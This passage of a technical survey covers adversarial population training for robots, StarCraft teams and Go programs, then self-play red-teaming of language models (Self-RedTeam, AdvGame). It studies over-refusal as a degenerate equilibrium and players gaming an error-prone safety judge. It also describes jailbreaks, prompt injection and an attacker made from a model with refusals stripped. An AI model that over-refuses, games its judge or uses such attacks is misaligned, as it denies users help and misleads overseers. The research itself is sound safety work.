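Several well-known systems used simpler rules for choosing opponents. In 2018, Bansal and colleagues trained simulated robots to wrestle and take penalty kicks. They drew each opponent at random from earlier versions instead of always using the latest. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions.

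AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of current and past agents. Its main agents played more often against past opponents that were hard to beat. The league also contained *exploiters*, agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in others. McAleer and colleagues describe the procedure as somewhat similar to PSRO, with some self-play added.

Favouring hard opponents can greatly change how often the team plays each adversary. Suppose a team wins 90% of its games against each of nine old adversaries and 50% against a tenth, and the league weights each opponent by the square of the team's loss rate. The tenth adversary then gets about 74% of the games, compared with 10% under equal weights. The team spends less time on opponents it already beats, but a newly added adversary can take up most of the games at once, so the mixture of opponents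 no longer changes slowly.

### Several adversaries that all keep learning

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, applied the idea to the single robots that RARL was designed for. Their method, RAP, starts with several randomly initialized adversaries and picks one uniformly at random for each episode. The robot learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it takes part in.

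Their motivating example is a robot walking east in a strong wind. If a single adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. A single adversary that chooses a new random direction at every step doesn't help much, because the pushes mostly cancel. After 100 pushes of equal strength, the total is typically only about 10 pushes in one direction, whereas a steady wind delivers all 100. To prepare for a steady wind from either side, the robot needs an adversary that picks a side for the whole episode, which a population of adversaries can provide.

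Vinitsky and colleagues tested RAP on three simulated robots. Policies trained against a single adversary were highly vulnerable to new adversaries, while RAP's policies were more robust and performed better when mass and friction changed. RAP did about as well as *domain randomisation*, in which a designer chooses a range of conditions to train on. The tests used individual robots, so they didn't measure coordination between teammates.

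RAP relies on chance to keep its adversaries different, and the guards with a shared coin show how that can fail. Suppose they face several intruders that all learn at the same rate. Every intruder faces the same guards, so all of them shift towards the same door at the same speed. Their average leaning c̄ follows

dc̄/dt = −2a,

exactly as a single intruder's leaning would. Until one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1, the guards and the population circle just as before. RAP has a better chance when a team has several separate weaknesses, since adversaries with different starting points may find different ones. Vinitsky and colleagues expect the adversaries to end up identical if there is only one way to make the robot fail.

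### Evolving a varied set of attackers

Yuan and colleagues designed ROMANCE to keep attackers strong and different from one another. It addresses the setting from the first section, in which an attacker can force its victims to take their lowest-ranked actions up to K times per episode.

An attacker that spends its budget at once may miss better opportunities later. ROMANCE therefore has each attacker maximise

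E[Σₜ γᵗ (−Rₜ − λ KL(v, p_ref))],

where v gives the probability of attacking each unit or holding back, and p_ref is a reference policy that attacks only 5% of the time. With λ = 0.04 and five units, attacking a particular unit becomes more likely than holding back only if it is worth about 0.18 more in estimated future reward.

Another term rewards the attackers as a group for choosing different victims. It is the average KL divergence between each attacker's choices and the group's average choices, measured in states where at least one of them attacked. For two attackers, it is 0 if they always choose alike and about 0.69 if they never do. A weight α balances this diversity against the damage the attackers do.

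ROMANCE also keeps an archive of up to 15 attackers. Each of its 800 generations has four stages:

1. The algorithm selects four attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage.
2. The team stays frozen while these attackers train.
3. The attackers stay frozen while the team trains against all four.
4. The algorithm compares each trained attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If they differ enough, it adds the new one. Otherwise it keeps one of the two at random. If the archive is over its limit, it deletes the oldest member.

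Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with plain QMIX and with versions of RARL and RAP adapted to the same setting. The table gives win rates in percent against strong attackers that the teams had not faced in training.

| StarCraft map | Plain QMIX | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 26.7 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 3m | 20.7 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 30.9 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 90.5 |
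| 8m | 42.7 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| MMM | 37.9 | 41.5 | 74.9 | 84.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 35.2 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 66.5 |

RAP did better than RARL on five of the six maps, although on 2s3z the gap was smaller than the margin of error on either result. ROMANCE did best on every map, and its lead over RAP was statistically significant on four of them. With no attack, ROMANCE was about as good as plain QMIX on most maps.

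The squads also behaved differently on the MMM map when an attack drew one unit away from the group. The squad without adversarial training kept fighting, while the ROMANCE squad fell back and waited for the unit to return.

### How much of the gain comes from the population?

The attackers in these tests came from extra runs of ROMANCE itself. None of the teams had met them, but ROMANCE-trained teams had an advantage because they had practised against attackers produced by the same method. On 2s3z, ROMANCE's lead over RAP shrank from 17.5 points against these attackers to 1.8 against random attacks, where ROMANCE won 89.1% of battles and RAP 87.3%. Some narrowing is expected because random attacks are weaker, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead would remain against strong attackers from another source. The next section covers how ROMANCE-trained teams fare against one such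 attack, Wolfpack.

On 2s3z, all the teams trained with an attack budget of K = 8. When K rose to 14 in testing, ROMANCE won 41.5% of battles, RARL 18.6% and RAP 14.0%. ROMANCE kept its lead, but RAP lost its advantage over RARL, which trains against a single adversary.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of attackers that ROMANCE selects in each generation. On 2s3z, the win rate under attack was 66.2% with two attackers, 68.8% with three and 81.6% with four, and it didn't rise further with five or six. The archive's size also affected the win rate, which was 71.2% with 11 members, 81.6% with 15 and 78.8% with 19, though the error margins are wide for the smallest and largest archives.

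In these comparisons, some of the apparent benefit of variety may come from extra practice. In the published pseudocode, RAP and ROMANCE collect games with every selected attacker before each update, while RARL collects games with only one. With the same number of updates, a team that faces four attackers therefore plays four times as many games as a team that faces one. A fairer test would give every method the same total number of games.

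Other experiments provide better evidence that variety matters. On the 3s_vs_3z map, setting α to 0 or 0.01, which almost removes the reward for diversity, hurt performance. Yuan and colleagues also plotted the behaviour of attackers that differed only in their random starting points, and most fell into a few tight clusters, as one would expect from the calculation for RAP and the two guards.

### Choosing the opponent and the environment together

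An adversary may be more dangerous in some environments than in others. For example, a team might beat an ambusher on open ground but not among walls. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method for two-player zero-sum games that accounts for this by selecting opponents and environments in pairs.

MAESTRO stores a population of opponents and, for each one, a list of environments in which the learner has high *regret*. Regret is the gap between the learner's score and the best possible score in that situation. Selecting for high regret avoids hopeless matches, because regret is zero when no policy could do better.

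An invented example shows why the pairing matters. The entries are regrets:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Opponent B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | |

Opponent A has the highest average of the opponents, and map 3 has the highest of the maps, but the learner has nothing left to learn from playing A on map 3. The most useful match is against B on map 3. A method that chose the opponent and map separately by their averages would miss this match.

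Samvelyan tested MAESTRO on a laser-tag game and a car-racing game. As training went on, MAESTRO selected laser-tag levels with more walls and race tracks with more sharp turns. Both games were one-on-one, so how well the approach works for teams is an open question. The same thesis uses a related search to find prompts that make language models misbehave, which a later section covers.

### The cost of the payoff table

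Comparing policies can take far more computation than storing them. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four players, each of whom has just added a tenth policy. This creates 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 new combinations to evaluate. At 1,000 games per combination, evaluating them takes about 3.4 million games, while training one new policy typically takes about 10,000.

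Team-PSRO avoids most of these evaluations by treating a team as one player. When a team and its adversary each add a tenth policy, they create 10² − 9² = 19 new pairings, or 19,000 games. But for two teams of two, Mix-and-Match has to evaluate 3,439 new combinations, as many as in the four-player example.

Liu and colleagues compare stored policies without separate evaluation games, using the results of games that the new policy plays during training. These results are rough because the new policy is still improving while it plays. The method also limits the number of stored policies, which leaves more training games for each. It produced less exploitable policies than existing methods that also avoid evaluation games.

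Two other papers from 2026 change how PSRO produces new policies. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* aims to train them with less data, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* generates them with language models.

### Variety that misses the real weakness

A team can train against many adversaries and still be unprepared for a new one. For example, 100 intruders might each pick door 0 with a different probability, spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. Every mixture of them favours door 0, so guards who train against them will always go there and will score 0 against an intruder that always picks door 1.

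Some PSRO variants encourage this kind of variety by favouring policies whose results against stored opponents differ from those of existing policies. Liu and colleagues point out that favouring such policies doesn't necessarily bring play closer to equilibrium. They prefer to measure diversity by how policies behave.

Behaviour-based diversity measures capture only differences in the behaviour they compare. ROMANCE's attackers differ in which units they attack and when, but they all force the attacked unit to take its lowest-ranked action. Adding more attackers of this kind can't prepare a team for one that makes a unit do something less obviously bad, such as leading its teammates into an ambush.

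### Forgetting when the archive is full

An archive that drops its oldest members can bring back the cycling it was meant to prevent. This happens in fictitious play with the shared-coin guards if each side responds only to the other's last 15 choices. Both sides soon alternate forever between 16 rounds at one door and 16 at the other. At some points, all 15 stored intruders use the same door, so the guards have no record of intruders who use the other one.

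ROMANCE also deletes its oldest attacker when the archive is full. With four new attackers per generation and room for 15, the whole archive could be replaced in four generations, but a similarity check slows the turnover. In the two-guards game, a new intruder at door 1 would match the one already stored, so it wouldn't replace the intruder at door 0. The check offers less protection in StarCraft, where new attackers can differ enough to enter the archive without being more useful than the ones they replace.

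Deleting the policy with the worst average results is risky too. Liu and colleagues note that a policy may lose to several weak opponents and still be the best answer to a strong one. Their method sorts the stored policies into ranked groups, keeping policies that beat each other in a cycle in the same group. It then removes the weakest member of the lowest group.

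## What does searching for a fresh adversary find, and does retraining fix it?

An archive contains only the adversaries that training has already produced. To find others, a designer can freeze the finished team and train a new adversary to make it fail, as in the exploitability test described earlier. Researchers call this new adversary an *adversarial policy*. If it wins, the designer can retrain the team to beat it, then freeze the team again and search for another.

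### The same chase in longer turns

Freezing the team gives the adversary an induced problem that stays the same throughout its training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, argue that a frozen victim is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. If the adversary is a team, its members are still moving targets for one another, even though the team they face is fixed.

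Each search is therefore a stationary problem, and so is each retraining against a frozen adversary. The loop is still alternating training, with very long turns. Suppose that two guards who share a coin always go to door 0. The search finds an intruder who always picks door 1. Retraining sends the guards to door 1, and the next search finds an intruder who always picks door 0. The guards score 1 after every retraining and 0 after every search.

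Keeping both intruders in the training set doesn't fully solve this. Against an equal mixture of the two, the guards average ½ whether they always go to door 0, always go to door 1 or toss their coin, so training on the average doesn't favor the coin. Rewarding their worst score against any stored intruder would favor it, because that score is 0 for either fixed door and ½ for the coin. Once the guards toss the coin, no intruder found by a new search can lower their score below ½.

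In this game, two adversaries cover every weakness. The experiments below show what happens when nobody knows how many there are.

### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had trained by playing against random older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversary trained against a fixed copy of the runner won 86% of the time. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the steps used to train the robots it attacked.

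To test how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but lost 78% against the normal blocker. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw it do. Unfamiliar behavior alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner retrained against both did better, though the normal blocker won 57% of games against it, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the search against each retrained runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had, and also beat the original runner.

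However, the new adversaries won differently, by lying down in the runner's way and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining had removed the confusion. They suggest that more rounds might protect against a range of adversaries, but one round isn't enough to test this.

### Finding holes in a superhuman Go program

Go provides a much longer test. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. Search is measured in *visits*, and more visits make KataGo stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), adversaries trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

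Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after only about 20 GPU-days of training (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against KataGo with this rule.

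A second search found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, already a superhuman level, and 72% at 10 million visits. It took about 2,200 GPU-days to train, about 110 times as many as the passing attack. It still loses to amateur human players, so it hadn't become good at Go. The weakness existed before the repair, which only blocked the easier attack.

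KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions where such an attack was under way. The ring-building adversary soon lost all 50 games against a retrained network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, for 1,155 GPU-days, and its win rate against that network recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but built them slightly differently.

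### Nine rounds of repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continuing training on positions from known attacks. The second was nine rounds of searching for a new adversary and retraining against it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

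They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The amount of training the table lists for each adversary includes the training of the earlier adversary it started from.

| Defence | New adversary's method | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 KataGo) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
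| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, after nine rounds of its own | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from an early starting point | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

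The last figure is high because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the existing adversary to it took less than that. The result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays against only itself may never see the positions that would expose the weakness.

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating positions prevented this. After the developer added positions from this attack and the December 2023 ring attack to the training data, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the ring attack's fell from 65% to 3%. However, the next attack, the larger ring, beat the retrained network after 293 GPU-days of further training.

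The nine-round experiment shows the same pattern in more detail. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest frozen adversary and the rest against itself. The defender usually learned to beat that adversary in more than 95% of games. The adversary then trained against the new defender.

Unlike the guards' chase, this one didn't go in circles. With at least 16 visits, each defender generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries generally beat the earlier defenders, so a cross-play table would show progress on both sides. The defender's training data still included games from every earlier round, which probably helped it remember how to beat the earlier adversaries. But all nine adversaries captured rings. They varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it, which makes almost no difference to a human defender, who can capture the stones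 inside first. The defender seems to have learned each variation without learning this general rule.

Nine rounds of retraining gave the defender some protection. Two adversaries that trained without access to the intermediate defenders won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Retraining also made the defender weaker in ordinary games, where the final version lost 66% of the time to the original 2022 KataGo.

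Later work on Go has made the known attack less effective. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that the original ring adversary's average success rate fell from 70% to 24%. But that adversary was trained against KataGo, and the paper leaves other adversarial strategies to future work, so the result doesn't show how the new network would fare against an adversary trained against it.

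### Attacking the units that come to help

In Go, each search could use any legal move. Research on teams often restricts the adversary much more, so a team may be safe only against adversaries under the same restrictions. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter in SMAC.

ROMANCE, described in the previous section, evolves varied attackers that choose which unit to hit and when. The Wolfpack attack also makes units take harmful actions, but it plans several hits together:

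1. It picks a moment when a learned model of the game predicts that an attack would do a lot of damage.
2. It hits one randomly chosen unit.
3. It estimates which other units would change their behaviour most in response, and hits those for the next three steps.

For example, if a wounded unit's teammates move to protect it, the attack disrupts those teammates. The matching defence, WALL, trains a team against Wolfpack attacks. The table shows average win percentages over six SMAC maps.

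| Training method | No attack | Random attack | Evolved single-target attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

ROMANCE teams held up well against the kind of attacker they had trained with, but on average they lost more than 40% of their battles under Wolfpack. Teams trained on random attacks did slightly better against Wolfpack. ROMANCE's varied attackers all hit single units, so its teams could learn to rely on the other units to help. Results varied widely between maps. On 8m, a battle between two squads of eight Marines, ROMANCE's win rate was 90.9% against evolved attackers and 28.6% under Wolfpack. On 3s_vs_3z, it won 98.6% of battles even under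 Wolfpack.

Part of Wolfpack's strength may come from changing more actions. Lee and colleagues' budget counts each step in which the attacker attacks, however many units it hits, whereas Yuan and colleagues' original definition counts each unit hit. On 8m, where Wolfpack follows up on three units, one attack can change 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions but counts as only four against the budget. The choice of targets and timing also matters, since an otherwise similar attack that chose them at random did less damage. On 3m, where the squad is so small that Wolfpack hits only one unit at a time, ROMANCE's win rate still fell from 85.8% to 34.8%.

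WALL's 93.4% under Wolfpack is the least surprising number in the table, because WALL trained against the same attack method, though the test attackers came from separate runs. WALL's 93.6% against evolved attackers is better evidence, since WALL hadn't trained for those, as ROMANCE had. But every attack in the table overrides the team's actions, and none is a new kind of attack designed to beat WALL. KataGo's first repairs would have looked just as good in a test against known adversaries.

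A more damaging attack doesn't always make better training, and widening the class of adversaries helps only if the team can still learn from them. WALL teams became more robust when the first target was random than when the attacker chose the most damaging one. On 8m, follow-up attacks on three units worked better than on one, but with four the team learned poorly. Teams also became less robust to other attacks when the training attacks concentrated too heavily on the most critical moments.

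### Attackers who see less or take no side

Limiting what the attacker can see does not necessarily make a team safe. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) attacked teams in simulated pursuit games using attackers that could see only part of the field, as might happen when sensors fail, opponents are out of range, or some areas are off limits. An attacker's best action can depend heavily on how many opponents it can see, so SUB-PLAY learns a separate policy for each number and switches between them. For numbers that come up rarely, it also uses experience from similar cases. It outperformed an earlier attack that did not divide the problem this way.

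Ma and colleagues found that adversarial retraining was insufficient against these attacks. Fine-tuning the team, or giving it several policies to switch between, reduced the attacks' success only moderately. They recommend updating deployed policies regularly and making the set of policies more varied, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

An adversary can attack without taking part in the contest. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the adversary controls bystanders, such as cars that share a road with the victim but play no part in its journey. All other policies stay frozen. The victim's reward may be private, so the bystanders' reward is based on visible signs of the victim's failure, such as damage or delay. A recurrent network estimates this reward from what the bystanders can see.

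These bystanders cut the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios. Peng and colleagues report that existing defences failed to stop the attack in a few experiments. This is weaker evidence about whether such weaknesses can be repaired than the nine rounds in Go, but it shows another gap in the adversary classes used for training. A team that has learned to cope with hijacked members and enemy squads may never have faced a harmful bystander.

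### Aiming for the equilibrium instead

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, try to avoid repair altogether by training towards a Nash equilibrium. They argue that repeated retraining need not converge even in simple two-player zero-sum games. In such a game, an adversary can't gain by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, so the equilibrium policy keeps at least its equilibrium score against any adversary trained later, and no other policy can guarantee more.

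Guo and colleagues prove that their method converges to an equilibrium, even when the value is not a bowl-shaped function of the players' parameters. In tests that included simulated robots and StarCraft II, agents trained with the method resisted existing adversarial policies better than agents trained with self-play or fictitious play.

The guarantee needs exactly two players with opposite rewards. Guards who toss separate coins count as two players, so the adversary makes a third, and training could take the guards to the scoreless equilibrium described earlier, where the guarantee is worthless. The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes where training ends up if it continues forever. It doesn't ensure any minimum performance from the policy a designer has when the computing budget runs out.

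Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, limit how much control the attacker has. At each step, the attacker controls another agent with probability ε, and otherwise that agent follows its normal policy μ₀. Its overall policy is

(1 − ε) μ₀(b | s) + ε μ(b | s),

where μ is whatever the attacker chooses. With ε = 1 the attacker has full control, as in the Go experiments. A small ε makes the attack harder to notice, because the agent mostly behaves as usual.

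For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the attack can lower the victim's value by at most 2ε/(1−γ)². This is in effect the earlier bound for a small update to the adversary, and it is just as loose in long games. With γ = 0.99 and control over 1% of steps (ε = 0.01), the bound is 200, though values range only from 0 to 100. Even so, in the trap game, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker that controls only 0.5% of steps can cut the team's value from 100 to about 67.

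Their defence uses the two-speed training described earlier, in which the attacker stays close to a best response while the victim changes slowly. They prove that this training reaches the most robust victim policy in polynomial time. In a small poker game and simulated robot sumo, it was more stable and more robust than training both sides at the same speed. The guarantee covers one victim facing attacks within the chosen ε, and does not extend to an attacker who gains more control or to a team whose members must coordinate while they defend.

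Two-speed training and repeated repair both use a strong adversary, but in two-speed training the victim takes only a small step before the adversary responds again, whereas in repeated repair it trains until it beats the current adversary. Small steps take a lot of compute when a good response is hard to find, because each step requires a new search. In the nine-round Go experiment, the average search took about 570 GPU-days. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take 570,000 GPU-days, although searches should take less compute when the victim has barely changed.

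### Would more rounds be enough?

The case for continuing to retrain is that learning to resist a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days on defence and 5,114 on finding adversaries, about 18 times as much. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually give full protection, and that the priority is therefore to find attacks faster. Samvelyan describes a possible shortcut called MADRID, which looks for situations that expose a policy's weaknesses without training an adversary. These situations could provide more material for each round, but MADRID doesn't produce an opponent that can steer play into them.

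Whether more rounds would work depends largely on how much each repair carries over to attacks the team hasn't seen. Suppose a program has 1,000 weaknesses. If each round fixes half of those that remain, ten rounds leave about one. If each round fixes 1%, nine rounds leave about 914, and it takes almost 700 rounds to get down to one. These numbers are invented, but the Go results look more like the second case. Retraining on one ring did little to protect against the next, even though a person who understands one can defend against them all.

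Some evidence suggests that attacks became harder. Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate against the retrained KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues found the final defender hard to beat at high visits when the adversary started from an early checkpoint. But the computation needed for a new attack didn't rise steadily. The larger ring took 293 GPU-days of further training to beat the May 2024 network. The previous ring had taken 1,098 GPU-days to beat an older, weaker network, though Tseng and colleagues attributed much of that time to an inefficient training schedule and bad luck.

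A search can also fail while weaknesses remain. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary did poorly against the defender it was training against. The adversary from round 9 later beat all three of those defenders, even at high visits, so a designer who had stopped at round 5 might have wrongly concluded that the defender was safe. The original ring adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, so a flat learning curve doesn't necessarily mean that the search will fail.

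On this evidence, I expect many more rounds of the same procedure to keep making attacks harder without removing the weakness. A method that makes each repair generalise better could change that, or population training that finds such attacks during ordinary learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO and DeepNash as candidates.

They also suggest that the defender could keep learning after deployment. This fits their measurements, because each repair took 8 to 85 GPU-days and each new attack took 238 to 1,195. A defender that noticed an attack quickly could counter it with much less compute than the attacker had used. It would still have to lose some games first, which is less serious for a Go program than for a team of drones.

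## Does the problem appear when language models attack and defend?

Developers have usually made language models safer by collecting prompts that draw harmful answers from the current model, training the model to refuse them, and repeating the process. Since 2025, several groups have trained a second learner to write the prompts while the first learns to resist them, so both change during training.

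### How safety training becomes a game

In the attacker–defender game from the first section, a model called the judge scores the answers. The attacker may try a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help, or a *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a web page or an email divert a model from its assigned task.

When language models attack and defend, there is often a single defender rather than a team. Many exchanges also last only one turn, which removes the factors of 1/(1−γ) that made the earlier bounds so loose. But the scoring is less reliable than in a simulated battle. SMAC always records correctly whether a unit has died, while a judge can misclassify a harmful answer as safe, and both players can learn to exploit such errors.

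Unlike the two guards, the defender also has the advantage of reading the prompt before it answers. In principle, a model could refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one, and it would have no reason to change when the attacker changed tactics. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, show that in their version of the game the best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's policy. This assumes that the prompt reveals the sender's purpose. If a novelist and a poisoner might send the same question, the best answer depends on how often each of them sends it.

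So the defender's best policy may hardly change. The prompts it trains on do change, though, and because one network produces all the answers, training on new attacks can undo what it learned from earlier ones. The attacker has no such stable best policy, because a prompt that works on one version of the defender may fail on the next.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Training starts from 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless. As attacker, the model rewrites a seed so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. Each role reasons before it writes, and the other role never sees that reasoning.

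The judge, a model called WildGuard, classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Those labels determine two reward terms. The table gives the defender's rewards in the main cases, assuming each term has size 1. The attacker gets the same numbers with the signs reversed.

| Prompt | Answer | Safety term | Refusal term | Defender's total |
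|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe and helpful | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Without harmless prompts, the defender could win by refusing everything. Both roles also earn a smaller reward for separating their reasoning from their answer, and the attacker earns another for keeping the seed's intent, whether harmful or harmless.

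The paper motivates the method with a theorem about a simpler game, in which a reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1 and a plain refusal scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. A defender that refuses everything scores 0, so at equilibrium the defender must average at least 0. If some prompt drew a negative score, the attacker would gain by sending that prompt every time, so the policies would not be an equilibrium.

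The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may seem. One possible equilibrium has a useless defender that refuses everything, facing an attacker that sends only requests for which no answer scores higher than a refusal. Refusing is then a best response, and the attacker can't push the defender's score below 0 with any other prompt. "Safe" means only safe according to the reward model. The reward in the table violates the theorem's assumption that a refusal scores 0, because refusing a harmful request earns the highest score available. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and the earlier sections give reason to doubt that it does.

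### What happens when one side stands still

The same paper compared self-play with training an attacker against a fixed defender, and with training a defender against fixed attacks, to find out whether both sides need to learn.

The attacker trained against a fixed defender found a tactic that worked and repeated it. When GPT-4o sorted this attacker's attacks into 35 known tactics, 86.3% fell under a single one, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. One would expect this from an induced problem, since the reward doesn't encourage variety and the most effective tactic stays effective. In self-play, a tactic stops earning reward once the defender has learned to recognise it.

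The defender trained on fixed attacks soon answered almost all of them safely, but it did worse than the self-play defender on most unseen tests. The next table covers Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Attack success is the share of adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, that drew a harmful answer. The last column shows how often a grader preferred the model's answers to everyday requests over GPT-4o's.

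| Training | Attack success | Everyday answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus fine-tuning | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus fine-tuning | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Fine-tuning on 30,000 answers written by the original model preserves the trained model's conversational quality, but loses ten points of the safety that self-play gained. Self-play still leads by 13 points when both models are fine-tuned. The seed prompts also came from WildJailbreak, however, so this test is not as different from the training as it could be. On DAN, a set of well-known jailbreaks, the two fine-tuned models were level at about 10%.

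The gains are unlikely to result from the model learning to satisfy one particular judge. Replacing WildGuard with a judge from another family during training, while still scoring with WildGuard, improved 8 of 11 measures. Self-RedTeam also reduced attack success in tests scored by other judges.

The three Qwen models were trained on single exchanges and remained more vulnerable to attacks over several turns of conversation. An automated attacker that could plan across turns succeeded against them 62%, 80% and 66% of the time after training, compared with 88%, 88% and 76% before. Training helped proportionally more against one kind of single-turn attack that repeatedly refines its prompt, reducing its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model from 21.8% to 10.8%. *MAGIC* addresses the weakness to multi-turn attacks more directly by training an attacker and a defender over several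 turns.

### Separate models for separate roles

Self-RedTeam saves memory by using a single set of weights for both attacker and defender, but an update that improves the attacks also changes the defender. The method partly compensates by comparing each role's rewards only with that role's average, a step the paper reports was critical.

Paulus and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to use the same model as attacker and defender. They say that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender, and that a model that learns to refuse may start refusing to attack. They ran into the second problem when the standard Llama 3.1 model would not write attacks, so they used a copy with its refusals removed as the attacker.

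AdvGame trains two models at the same time and also changes their rewards. In a zero-sum game, an attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a proper refusal. This resembles the self-sabotage problem described earlier. AdvGame therefore gives the attacker the opposite goal instead of the negative of the defender's score. The attacker is rewarded when the defender declines a harmless request or complies with a harmful one, so neither model gains anything from gibberish.

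AdvGame's judge compares two answers and picks the better one, because language models are poor at giving consistent absolute scores. And to steady the training, slowly changing averages of the two models generate the games:

averaged weights ← (1 − γ) × averaged weights + γ × current weights,

where γ is here a small mixing rate, not a discount factor. Paulus and colleagues found that training was more stable with these averages. That is a little surprising, since in the two-guards game a team that responded to a lagged average of its opponent spiralled outward. AdvGame also penalises each model for moving away from a reference model, which the guards in that example did not, and such a pull can outweigh the effect of the lag.

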